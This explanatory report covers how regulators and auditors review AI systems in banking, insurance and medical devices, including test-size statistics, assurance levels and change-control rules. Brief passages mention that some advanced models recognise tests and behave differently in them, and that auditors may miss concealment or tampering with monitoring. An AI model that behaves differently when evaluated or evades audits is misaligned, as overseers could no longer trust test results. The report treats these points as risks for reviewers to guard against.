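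A bank that let an AI agent handle requests from borrowers in difficulty might face questions on most of the components. The bank would document, for instance, that the agent may postpone up to two payments but may not change an interest rate, and that requests mentioning illness or bereavement go to staff. Tests could check whether the agent keeps to those limits when a customer argues with it, and whether staff can take over if the bank switches it off. If the bank later allowed the agent to postpone six payments, that would probably count as a material change that required a new assessment.

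Average accuracy would be a poor measure of such an agent because it does not show how serious the mistakes are. If the agent handled 100,000 requests a month and got 99.9% of them right, it would still make 100 mistakes, which could range from a misspelt name to a family losing its home. The OCC's framework therefore covers monitoring for rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. Under the framework, the range, rigour and frequency of testing depend on how material the use is, so a bank does not have to show a fixed number of tests.

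Nearly all of this is optional for both examiners and banks. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework and did not intend it to create enforceable standards, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an AI agent makes bad loans, for example, the examiner treats the problem as a credit risk.

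### State bank examiners

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state agencies, released its AI Supervisory Framework on 16 September. Its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, described it as a resource for examiners of state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms. Pape reported that the framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

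The state playbook covers generative AI and banks with less than $30 billion in assets, both of which SR 26-2 mostly leaves out. Most state-chartered banks are far below that size. The playbook also covers nonbank lenders, which federal bank examiners do not routinely visit. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reported in November that state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision, with more concrete expectations about how firms document their use of AI, manage its risks and protect consumers. A small state bank may therefore get more detailed questions about its chatbot from the state than from its federal supervisor.

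### Insurance commissioners

Individual states supervise insurers in the United States, and their commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC has developed an evaluation tool made up of questionnaires, called exhibits, that a state regulator can send to an insurer. It suggests starting with Exhibit A, which covers the company's use of AI. If the answers show that this use is very limited or carries little risk, the regulator may stop there. In a 2025 draft of the tool, the later exhibits covered governance, high-risk systems and the data they use.

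The answers should affect the kind, timing and extent of the regulator's further examination work. An insurer that uses AI only to draft advertisements might hear nothing more, while one that uses it to set prices and reject claims could expect further exhibits. An insurer that has already given the information to any state can refer to its earlier response instead of repeating it.

This saves work for both sides, but the first screening depends on what the insurer reports. A company may not know that a claims system it bought contains a machine-learning model, or may describe the system as a minor aid when staff almost always follow its advice. Exhibit A would not show either error, so a regulator might want to check a few low-risk answers against claims records.

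In August 2026, PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* described regulators as moving AI governance "from the policy manual into the examination file".

### Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom

Some other countries apply model risk guidance more broadly than the US federal agencies do. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its model risk guideline, E-23, in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning, so a Canadian insurer cannot leave a system out of its inventory just because the system generates text.

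In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents. A firm would judge the materiality of each AI use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. SR 26-2 bases materiality on exposure and purpose, and has no exact counterpart to the reliance factor.

In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, has applied model risk principles since May 2024. They cover banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Mostly larger banks have this permission, so the effect is similar to that of the $30 billion asset threshold in SR 26-2, although the PRA sets no such threshold.

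### Does guidance without duties shape the evidence?

Lawyers and journalists who follow bank supervision often suggest that banks prepare what examiners' guidance mentions, even when it isn't required. Schroeder wrote that banks "typically comply closely" with guidance like the OCC's framework. Morrison Foerster told clients that the framework creates no expectations but shows what examiners may consider. Banks have an incentive to prepare because writing down an agent's permissions takes little work, and a bank that cannot produce them when an examiner asks starts the examination badly.

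The evidence for this is thin. It consists of general observations by people who follow the banks or are paid to advise them, and none of them compared banks' files before and after new guidance appeared.

The order of events also suggests that guidance is only part of the explanation. Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a law firm's note from February, described a framework of 230 control objectives developed with more than 100 financial institutions. Many of the controls call for specific evidence that should withstand audit and supervisory review. The industry produced this list two months before SR 26-2 and nine months before the OCC's framework. Banks may prepare evidence because they expect some kind of examination, and then use guidance from any source to decide what form the evidence should take.

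Banks could also influence regulators. Lowenstein noted that state regulators look to such frameworks to learn about emerging best practice. If so, examiners could ask banks in the autumn about a control that banks themselves proposed in February. Banks would be able to answer such questions, but the questions might leave out topics that banks would rather avoid.

Some of this evidence would exist even without supervisory guidance. A lender wants to know whether its model predicts defaults, because it loses money if the model is wrong. Federal law also requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which they can hardly do without some record of how the model works.

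SR 26-2 offers a chance to test whether guidance determines what banks prepare. If it does, validation files should become thinner at banks just below $30 billion in assets and change less at banks just above. If the files stay the same in both groups, commercial interest, other laws or habit probably matter more. Only the agencies could easily make this comparison, because the files are confidential. Until someone does, it is reasonable to believe that guidance affects which documents a bank keeps and how it arranges them, but there is little basis for saying that it affects how carefully the bank tests its models.

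### How much freedom to leave banks and examiners

Banks have a reasonable case for flexible guidance. The same model can be a serious risk at one bank and a trivial one at another, and a fixed list of tests for AI agents could be out of date within months. Detailed requirements also cost small banks more in proportion to their size. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, similarly favors lighter treatment for low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners have tools they can use even without rules written for AI.

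Those tools are less useful if examiners cannot easily criticise what they find. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for issuing and escalating criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The concern was that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep ahead of risks that AI worsens, particularly cyberattacks. Pape (2026) wrote in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and that state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

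An examiner who finds that a bank never tested its AI agent's limits would have trouble showing, before any harm occurs, that this meets the OCC and FDIC's new definition of an unsafe practice, because the missing tests would have measured the risk. Supporters of this higher bar can argue that examiners used to spend too much time on paperwork, and that a bank with a long list of minor criticisms may neglect a serious one. That argument is fair for missing signatures and late reports, but weaker for a new AI system, where a gap in testing may be the only warning before something goes wrong.

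## How much evidence is enough

An examiner who finds that a bank never tested its AI agent can ask for tests, but must then decide how many are enough. Accepting too few may leave a bad agent serving customers, while insisting on a near-perfect record may force the bank to withdraw a good one. More tests can reduce both risks, but they cost money and never eliminate either. A reviewer who accepts evidence as sufficient is therefore choosing how much of each risk to accept.

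### No failures in 2,995 tests

Suppose the agent may postpone at most two loan payments, and the bank claims that the agent exceeds this limit in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Testers run n simulated conversations with the agent, and it never exceeds the limit.

Let p be the agent's true failure rate. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and, if the tests are independent, passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The reviewer wants an agent that fails 1 time in 1,000 to have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

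0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The bank therefore needs 2,995 tests. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p. Equivalently, n tests without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A clean record does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the agent is good enough. It means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass every test at most 5% of the time. The number of tests grows quickly as the reviewer tolerates fewer failures, and more slowly as the reviewer asks for more confidence:

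| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure, 95% confidence | Tests without a failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

This standard can reject good systems. An agent that fails once in 10,000 conversations fails a tenth as often as the bank claims, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least one of the 2,995 tests. If the reviewer allowed one failure, the bank would need about 4,740 tests to keep the same 5% limit on the chance of accepting a bad agent. The good agent's chance of rejection would then fall to about 8%, so the roughly 1,750 extra tests would mainly protect the bank from an unlucky result.

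### Results for subgroups

Now suppose a program for reading scans detects a disease in 190 of 200 affected patients, or 95%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a proportion, contains every true rate p that satisfies

|0.95 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/200)

The interval runs from about 91% to 97%. If 20 of the patients belong to a minority group and the program detects the disease in 19 of them, the rate is again 95%, but the interval runs from about 76% to 99%. The program might miss one in four affected patients in that group, and the study could not rule it out. (A simpler textbook formula puts the observed rate under the square root instead of p. For 19 out of 20, its upper limit is about 105%, which is impossible.)

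A reviewer who wanted the same precision for the minority group would need 200 affected patients from it. If the group makes up a tenth of patients and the maker recruits at random, the study would need 2,000 affected patients in all. If one person in five has the disease, the maker would have to examine 10,000 people instead of 1,000. It could avoid most of the extra examinations by recruiting the 180 additional affected patients from the minority group alone.

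The reviewer could also accept less precision. With 57 detections among 60 affected patients, the interval runs from about 86% to 98%, which may be narrow enough to rule out a serious disparity. The FDA makes a similar compromise on subgroups in its draft guidance.

### When a useless product is worth submitting

A maker may know its product is useless and still apply for approval, because it could pass the test by luck and earn a lot. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows when this is profitable. Let α be the probability that a useless product passes, c the cost of the test, and R the maker's earnings from approval. On average the maker receives αR and pays c, so it gains by applying whenever αR exceeds c. To deter such makers, a regulator must keep α at or below c/R.

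The main example is a drug trial that costs $10 million. A useless drug has a 5% chance of passing, and a useful one has an 80% chance. The table extends the example to other levels of earnings.

| Earnings from approval | Average gain from submitting a useless drug at α = 5% | Highest α that deters the maker |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | −$7.5 million | 20% |
| $100 million | −$5 million | 10% |
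| $1 billion | +$40 million | 1% |
| $10 billion | +$490 million | 0.1% |

When approval is worth $1 billion to a drug's maker, the 5% standard makes submitting useless drugs profitable on average. If makers had 20 useless drugs for every useful one and submitted them all, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless. Under a 0.5% standard, a maker would lose $5 million on average by submitting a useless drug. When approval is worth $50 million, the 5% standard is stricter than it needs to be to deter useless submissions, and it keeps out some useful drugs.

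Lowering α also makes a useful product more likely to fail. In a standard one-sided test, lowering α from 5% to 0.5% with the same number of patients would cut a useful product's chance of passing from 80% to about 46%. The maker would need nearly twice as many patients to restore the 80% chance.

How a regulator combines studies can matter more than the threshold for each one. Bates and colleagues considered simplified versions of the FDA's rules for drugs. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of success in each of two trials, its chance of passing is 0.0625% when it must succeed in both and 4.94%, about 79 times as high, when success in either is enough. If the trials cost $50 million in total and an approved drug would earn $10 billion, the maker of a useless drug would lose $44 million on average under the stricter rule and gain $444 million under the looser one. The FDA uses judgement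 instead of a fixed formula, and the looser rule is more lenient than its usual practice.

The α a regulator needs depends on the ratio of testing costs to expected earnings, not on the size of either. A maker of AI software that can test on existing records for $200,000 and expects to earn $20 million from clearance has the same 1% ratio as the maker of the $1 billion drug, so the regulator again needs an α of 1% or less. Cheap tests make good evidence easier to collect, but they also make it cheaper for a maker to test a product that doesn't work in the hope that it passes by chance.

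The argument applies less well to a bank that builds a credit model for its own use, because the bank will lose money on bad loans if a useless model passes review. The argument also assumes that the maker knows the product is useless. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, allow the maker to be unsure whether the product works, and look for the threshold that best balances false approvals against false rejections. They checked their model against public data on drug approvals.

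### When the calculations mislead

The figure of 2,995 holds only if the tests are independent. If testers write 300 requests to the bank's agent and word each one ten ways, they have 3,000 conversations. But if the agent always handles all ten versions of a request the same way, those conversations provide only as much evidence as 300 independent tests. If none fail, the testers can claim only a failure rate below about 1 in 100.

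*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents, points out that two auditors may miss the same faults even if they share no tools or components. It cites an analysis in which a second check that misses the same faults makes matters worse. For example, a first check might pass 900 sound systems and 10 faulty ones. If a second check misses the same 10 and wrongly rejects 90 of the sound ones, the share of faulty systems among those that pass rises from 1.1% to 1.2%.

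The tests must also resemble real use. An agent that never breaks its limit in English but does so in 1 of every 100 conversations in Spanish would pass any number of English tests. At a bank where a fifth of customers write in Spanish, it would fail in about 1 of every 500 conversations overall. Some advanced models also recognise tests and may behave differently in them, which is why *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes restricting the safety claims based on such tests.

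Tests chosen after the results are in can be almost worthless. If a maker with a useless product ran 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of success, and submitted the best, it would have a 64% chance of passing. If the extra analyses cost nothing, the maker in the $100 million example would gain $54 million on average instead of losing $5 million.

Smaller changes of plan matter too. Suppose the bank plans 2,995 tests with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and then extends the study to 4,740 tests with one failure allowed. Either plan alone would limit the risk of accepting a bad agent to 5%, but having two chances to pass raises it to nearly 8%.

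A reviewer can prevent this by fixing the plan in advance, or can use a measure of evidence that allows for early stopping. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the analysis of Bates and colleagues to makers who watch the results arrive and choose when to stop. It uses an "e-process", a running score that averages at most 1 for a useless product, no matter when the maker stops. Such a product has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching a score of 100, so a regulator that approves products at that score keeps α at or below 1%, however often the maker looks at the data.

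Selection can also happen at publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because of concerns about trade secrets. Even if a developer removes findings only to protect trade secrets, readers cannot tell how well the published findings represent the full set.

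### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants can describe confidence without relying on a sample size. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the general standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) for reviewing subjects other than past financial results. It starts from "engagement risk", the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information under review contains a material misstatement. A material misstatement is an error or omission large enough to matter to the people who rely on the information.

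For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "the bank's figures are accurate in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk, does less work, and states only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement. An audit of a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance and a review of them gives limited assurance, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

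A bank might state that the default rates its credit model predicts are within one percentage point of the actual rates. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the staff who produced the figures, compare quarterly totals and ask about anything odd. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably also test the controls over the data, trace a sample of loans back to payment records and recalculate the rates month by month.

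Limited assurance must raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential", but it can be anywhere from that minimum to just short of reasonable assurance. Because this range is wide, the IAASB requires the report to summarise what the auditor did. An auditor may give different levels of assurance on different parts of a subject, for example reasonable assurance on the default rates and limited assurance on the bank's handling of complaints.

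The IAASB considers the level of assurance a matter of professional judgement that auditors cannot ordinarily express as a number. Reasonable assurance therefore does not mean 95% confidence. A confidence interval covers only sampling uncertainty, while an auditor must also consider whether the bank's records are genuine and complete. Engagement risk includes the risk of missing a real problem but not the risk of raising a false alarm, even though the bank bears the consequences of a false alarm.

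An auditor cannot make up for a vague claim by offering less assurance. If "the model is fair" is too vague for reasonable assurance, it is also too vague for limited assurance.

### Four levels for frontier AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a longer scale for companies that develop "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former policy chief at OpenAI and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits.

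The proposal would have outside auditors use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare developers' practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a sound model can still cause harm if, for example, staff remove its safeguards for internal use. The proposal calls it an "abstraction error" when an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a whole system or company from a partial view of it.

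The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how far an auditor has ruled out such errors and how much the auditor still takes on trust.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of one system through its ordinary interface, with safety filters on and off; company statements; a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; capabilities that need skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
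| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Partial access to the system's inner workings; samples of training logs; repeats of some company tests; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
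| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; physical checks of hardware; surprise inspections; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

In an AAL-1 report, auditors might state that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues accept that work at this level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They also check that the model they tested is the one the company deploys. They can expect to find carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they still assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

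At AAL-3, auditors could detect most concealment, but a reader who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on their report when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is for such readers. It is based partly on arms control, and the proposal suggests that governments might one day use it to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. With large investments, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain.

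### Doubts about the levels

Shea Brown, who works at the audit firm BABL AI, doubts that the field needs new scales of this kind. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) does not discuss the AALs by name, but it lists "opinion tiering" among the things existing assurance standards already provide. Brown thinks the main shortage is of suitable criteria. The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of the largest online platforms, and the European Commission chose to require reasonable assurance. Auditors could check whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but they had few agreed criteria for how its algorithms should behave, so each firm developed its own. Brown's firm sells audits and has an interest in how the profession develops, but the example supports the point that a high level of assurance is of little use if nobody has agreed what the system should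 do.

Unlike the accountants' two levels, Brundage and colleagues' AALs separate an auditor who trusts the company's documents from one who has allowed for forgery. This is a real advantage, but an auditor who moves up the AAL scale also has to examine more of the company to become surer of each conclusion. A hospital that wants strong evidence about one narrow claim, such as how often a model misreads a drug dose, may not need the auditor to inspect every training run. Under ISAE 3000, it could ask for reasonable assurance on that claim alone.

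How much an audit gains from more access to a model depends on what it is testing. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the model they could see. More queries and larger auditing networks helped more than a view inside the model when estimating the gap between its average predictions for two groups. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had replaced the model's real answers. Both experiments used small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a frontier system. But the result on group differences fits the subgroup calculation, since seeing inside a program does not add patients to a subgroup that has only 20.

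The descriptions of the four levels also do not specify a number of tests. Brown raises this gap about AI assurance in general, asking how many of a system's outputs make a sufficient sample. Suppose an AAL-1 team makes 300 independent attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and all fail. By the rule of three, this supports a success rate below about 1 in 100. If the true rate were 1 in 200, the team would still have had a 22% chance of seeing no success, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

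AAL-4 also raises a technical doubt because it relies partly on hardware attestation, in which a chip proves cryptographically which software it ran. *Who Audits Whom* notes that this proof does not show that the software behaved correctly, and that methods for verifying a frontier model's computations are not ready for ordinary use.

A label could also make a weak audit look respectable. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, warns that auditors can satisfy the wording of a standard without achieving what its writers intended. This is easier when the standard is loose, as the AALs still are. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the January proposal "provides only a vision" and that real auditing standards would need much more detail. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that existing accounting and testing firms could do the audits,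 or that new companies could form to do them.

Nobody has measured how often audits at each level reach the wrong conclusion, so it is hard to decide how much to pay for a higher level. On the proposal's rough estimates, moving from the most expensive AAL-1 audit to the cheapest AAL-2 audit costs an extra $400,000. If a missed fault would cost $100 million, the extra work pays for itself if it cuts the chance of missing such a fault by at least 0.4 percentage points. A buyer would have to guess whether AAL-2 achieves that reduction, though it seems modest. Auditors could start to measure the reduction by planting known faults in test systems and counting how many each kind of audit finds.

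## How long a review stays valid when the system changes

When a bank's agent passes 2,995 tests without a failure, the result is evidence about one version of the agent, one mix of customers and one task. If any of these changes, the failure rate may change too, so the result may no longer hold.

### Four ways a conclusion goes out of date

Retraining a model on newer data can improve its results on average but worsen them for some people, such as patients whose data was recorded on one type of machine. The earlier results for each subgroup may therefore no longer hold.

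A model's inputs may change while the model stays the same. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a hospital that links several AI systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. Suppose the ward system monitors patients who score above 10% more closely. If an update to the first system lowers a patient's score from 12% to 8%, the patient loses the closer monitoring even though nobody has changed the ward system.

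The firm may put the system to a new use. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to choose employees for promotion. Tests on applicants do not show how well the tool works on employees.

The fourth cause is a silent update by a supplier, in which a company that runs the model behind another firm's product replaces it without notice. The update may leave no trace in the firm's records, whereas retraining and new uses usually begin with a decision that a reviewer can find there. The reviewer therefore has to look for silent updates in measurements, such as a sudden change in the answers to a fixed set of questions.

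### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

Device makers generally need a new FDA authorization before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrained its model every few months would spend much of its time on submissions. With a predetermined change control plan, it can ask the FDA to authorize specific future changes together with the device. Officials explained in the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that the plan is optional.

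The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain. The FDA (2025) reissued the final guidance in August with the same three components, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. These changes might include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from more phone cameras, or improving results for a subgroup of the intended patients. The maker states how often it expects to make each change, whether software or people will make it, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at certain hospitals. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

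The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The maker fixes the acceptance criteria in advance and compares the new version with the original and the previous version. It keeps the test data away from the developers. If it plans to reuse the data, it explains how it will stop the developers from gradually learning what the data contain. If an update fails testing and the maker cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the update. It may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, but a reviewer should look closely at these repeat tests.

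The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others, and how the tests control those risks. For example, a maker might test a retrained model with the old sensor, then test the old model with a new sensor. Neither test would show how the retrained model works with the new sensor.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker checks each proposed change in this order:

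1. Does the description of modifications include the change?
2. Did the maker follow the protocol, and did the new version meet the criteria?
3. If both answers are yes, the maker records the change, updates the label and releases the new version without another submission.
4. If either answer is no, the maker assesses the change under the ordinary rules, which in most cases require a new submission for a change of this kind.

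Departing from an authorised plan generally makes it illegal to sell the device.

### A permitted change and a forbidden one

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within an agreed margin of the original device's.

Suppose the original model detects 90% of episodes and the margin is three percentage points. The retrained model cuts false alarms from ten to six per patient per day and detects 1,780 of 2,000 test episodes, or 89%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 87.6% to 90.3%. Since the lower end is above 87%, the maker can release the update. If the test had included only 500 episodes and the model had detected 445, the rate would still be 89%, but the interval would start at about 86% and the update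 would fail.

The maker measures the margin from the original device, so small losses cannot add up over successive updates the way they might over generations of 510(k) devices.

Suppose the maker finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The plan contains no such claim and no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new submission, even if the model predicts well.

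Even a change on the list requires a new submission if the maker doesn't follow the protocol. In an example about ventilator settings, the maker retrains the model as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

The FDA reviews the maker's plan for updating a device before any of the updates exist, and the maker judges the results. The agency does not intend to re-examine changes made under the plan when the maker next files a submission. This therefore depends heavily on the maker's honesty and its quality system. Experience with devices that keep learning in use is also limited. Healthcare Dive reported in late 2024 that the FDA had not authorised any.

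### "Substantial modification" in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. If another company makes the modification, that company takes on the provider's duties. According to CERRE, general EU guidance on product rules allows a maker to reuse tests of anything the change did not affect. Lawmakers agreed this year to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems to late 2027 or 2028.

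Changes planned in advance are treated similarly to those in an FDA plan. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined and documented at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. They must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

The FDA tells makers in some detail what a plan should contain, but the EU's equivalent is less settled. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which it was still preparing in June 2026. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider that anticipates many changes may avoid later reassessments, so whoever checks the initial assessment should ask for evidence on each anticipated change.

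| Change | Under FDA rules | Under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | No new submission if the plan covers it and the tests succeed | Not substantial if planned and assessed at the start; otherwise depends on its effect on compliance |
| New inputs | A plan can cover more phones with adequate cameras, but adding thermal images outside the plan needs a submission | Depends on the effect on compliance; a change in a linked system may escape the test |
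| New use | A new intended use needs a submission and cannot be part of a plan | Substantial if it modifies the assessed purpose and the provider had not planned it |
| Supplier's update | The maker remains responsible for the finished device | Depends largely on what the initial assessment anticipated |

### An agent whose supplier updates it every month

Suppose a company sells an agent that phones patients after heart surgery, asks about symptoms and books an urgent appointment if it recognises an emergency. The company built it on a general-purpose language model, which the supplier updates every month. Assume the FDA regulates the agent as a device and the EU classifies it as a high-risk system.

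The maker could list "move to the supplier's next model" in its FDA plan, but it could not describe what would change or how the supplier would retrain the model. It could only specify what the agent must still be able to do afterwards. The FDA has not settled whether that is enough. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and sets no policy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the discussion paper raises the possibility of retesting a modified device on the same capabilities, with a change control plan as one way to arrange this.

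If the agent may miss at most 1 in 1,000 emergencies, each monthly update would have to handle 2,995 simulated emergencies without a failure, or about 36,000 a year. An agent that misses only 1 in 10,000 would pass all twelve rounds about 3% of the time. If three of the year's updates missed more than 1 in 1,000, there would still be up to a 14% chance that at least one of them passed.

When an update fails the maker's test, the maker should keep the old version, but the supplier may have withdrawn it. The maker would then have to take the agent out of service or run the version that failed. If the supplier updated the model without telling the maker, patients would be talking to the new model before the maker could test it.

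Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to updates to suppliers' models, for example through contracts or technical controls. The agency also suggested that model suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information with it, which device makers could then refer to in their submissions. The file could include a commitment to announce updates, but the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose".

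In the EU, the maker could try to include monthly updates in its initial assessment, but it would still have to determine the changes in advance, which it can't do for a model it doesn't control. The exception for planned changes also refers to systems that continue to learn, and replacing the whole model may not count as learning. CERRE treats a supplier's replacement of the underlying model as an open question. The case for a new assessment would be much stronger if the maker also let the new model use hospital software to change prescriptions.

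Both regimes work best when the maker decides when the system changes. For an agent like this one, a reviewer should therefore read the supplier's contract as carefully as the test results. The important terms are how much notice the supplier gives and how long the maker can stay on a version that has passed.

### Periodic or continuous evidence

If a supplier updates a medical agent every month and a reviewer examines it once a year, patients will be using a version the reviewer never saw for about eleven months of the year. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, attributes this problem to approval procedures designed for a "frozen artifact". Supporters of continuous evidence want makers to keep showing that a system works. Banks already monitor their models between validations, but these proposals would also let the continuous evidence replace some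 of the periodic review.

*Beyond P-Values* (2026) proposes that regulators set limits on measures such as calibration (how closely predicted risks match what happens) and require makers to stay within them. Systems that stayed well inside the limits could have fewer reviews. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps makers obtain clearance, argues that a study before sale shows how a system performs at only one moment, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. It wants the FDA to accept less evidence before sale in return for more afterwards, which would save its clients money. The FDA has asked for views on such a trade.

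Monitoring works well for faults that are common and easy to see, but it is a poor substitute for testing before release when faults are rare. Suppose the heart surgery agent makes 3,000 calls a month, 5% of them involve emergencies, and an update causes it to miss 6% of those. Clinicians who check 100 random calls a month would find a missed emergency about once every three months, by which time the agent would have missed about 30. A test of 300 simulated emergencies before release would produce about 18 failures on the first day.

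Continuous evidence also takes a lot of clinicians' time. If a clinician took five minutes to grade each of 2,995 test calls, every update would need about 250 hours of work. Innolitics suggests that people grade a smaller sample and a language model learn to grade the rest. However, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no standard for validating a model used as a judge. If the judge also runs on a model that its supplier updates, a change in the scores could come from the agent or from the judge. The maker could check whether the judge has changed by having it regrade calls that clinicians have already graded.

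Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a maker checks 20 measures every day and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 73 false alarms a year. With three real problems a year, about 96% of alarms would be false, and staff might start to ignore them. Cutting the chance to 0.1% would leave about seven false alarms a year, but staff would take longer to notice a gradual decline. *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an article on Mondaq, describes a compromise in which a maker of imaging software combines automatic alerts with periodic review by radiologists.

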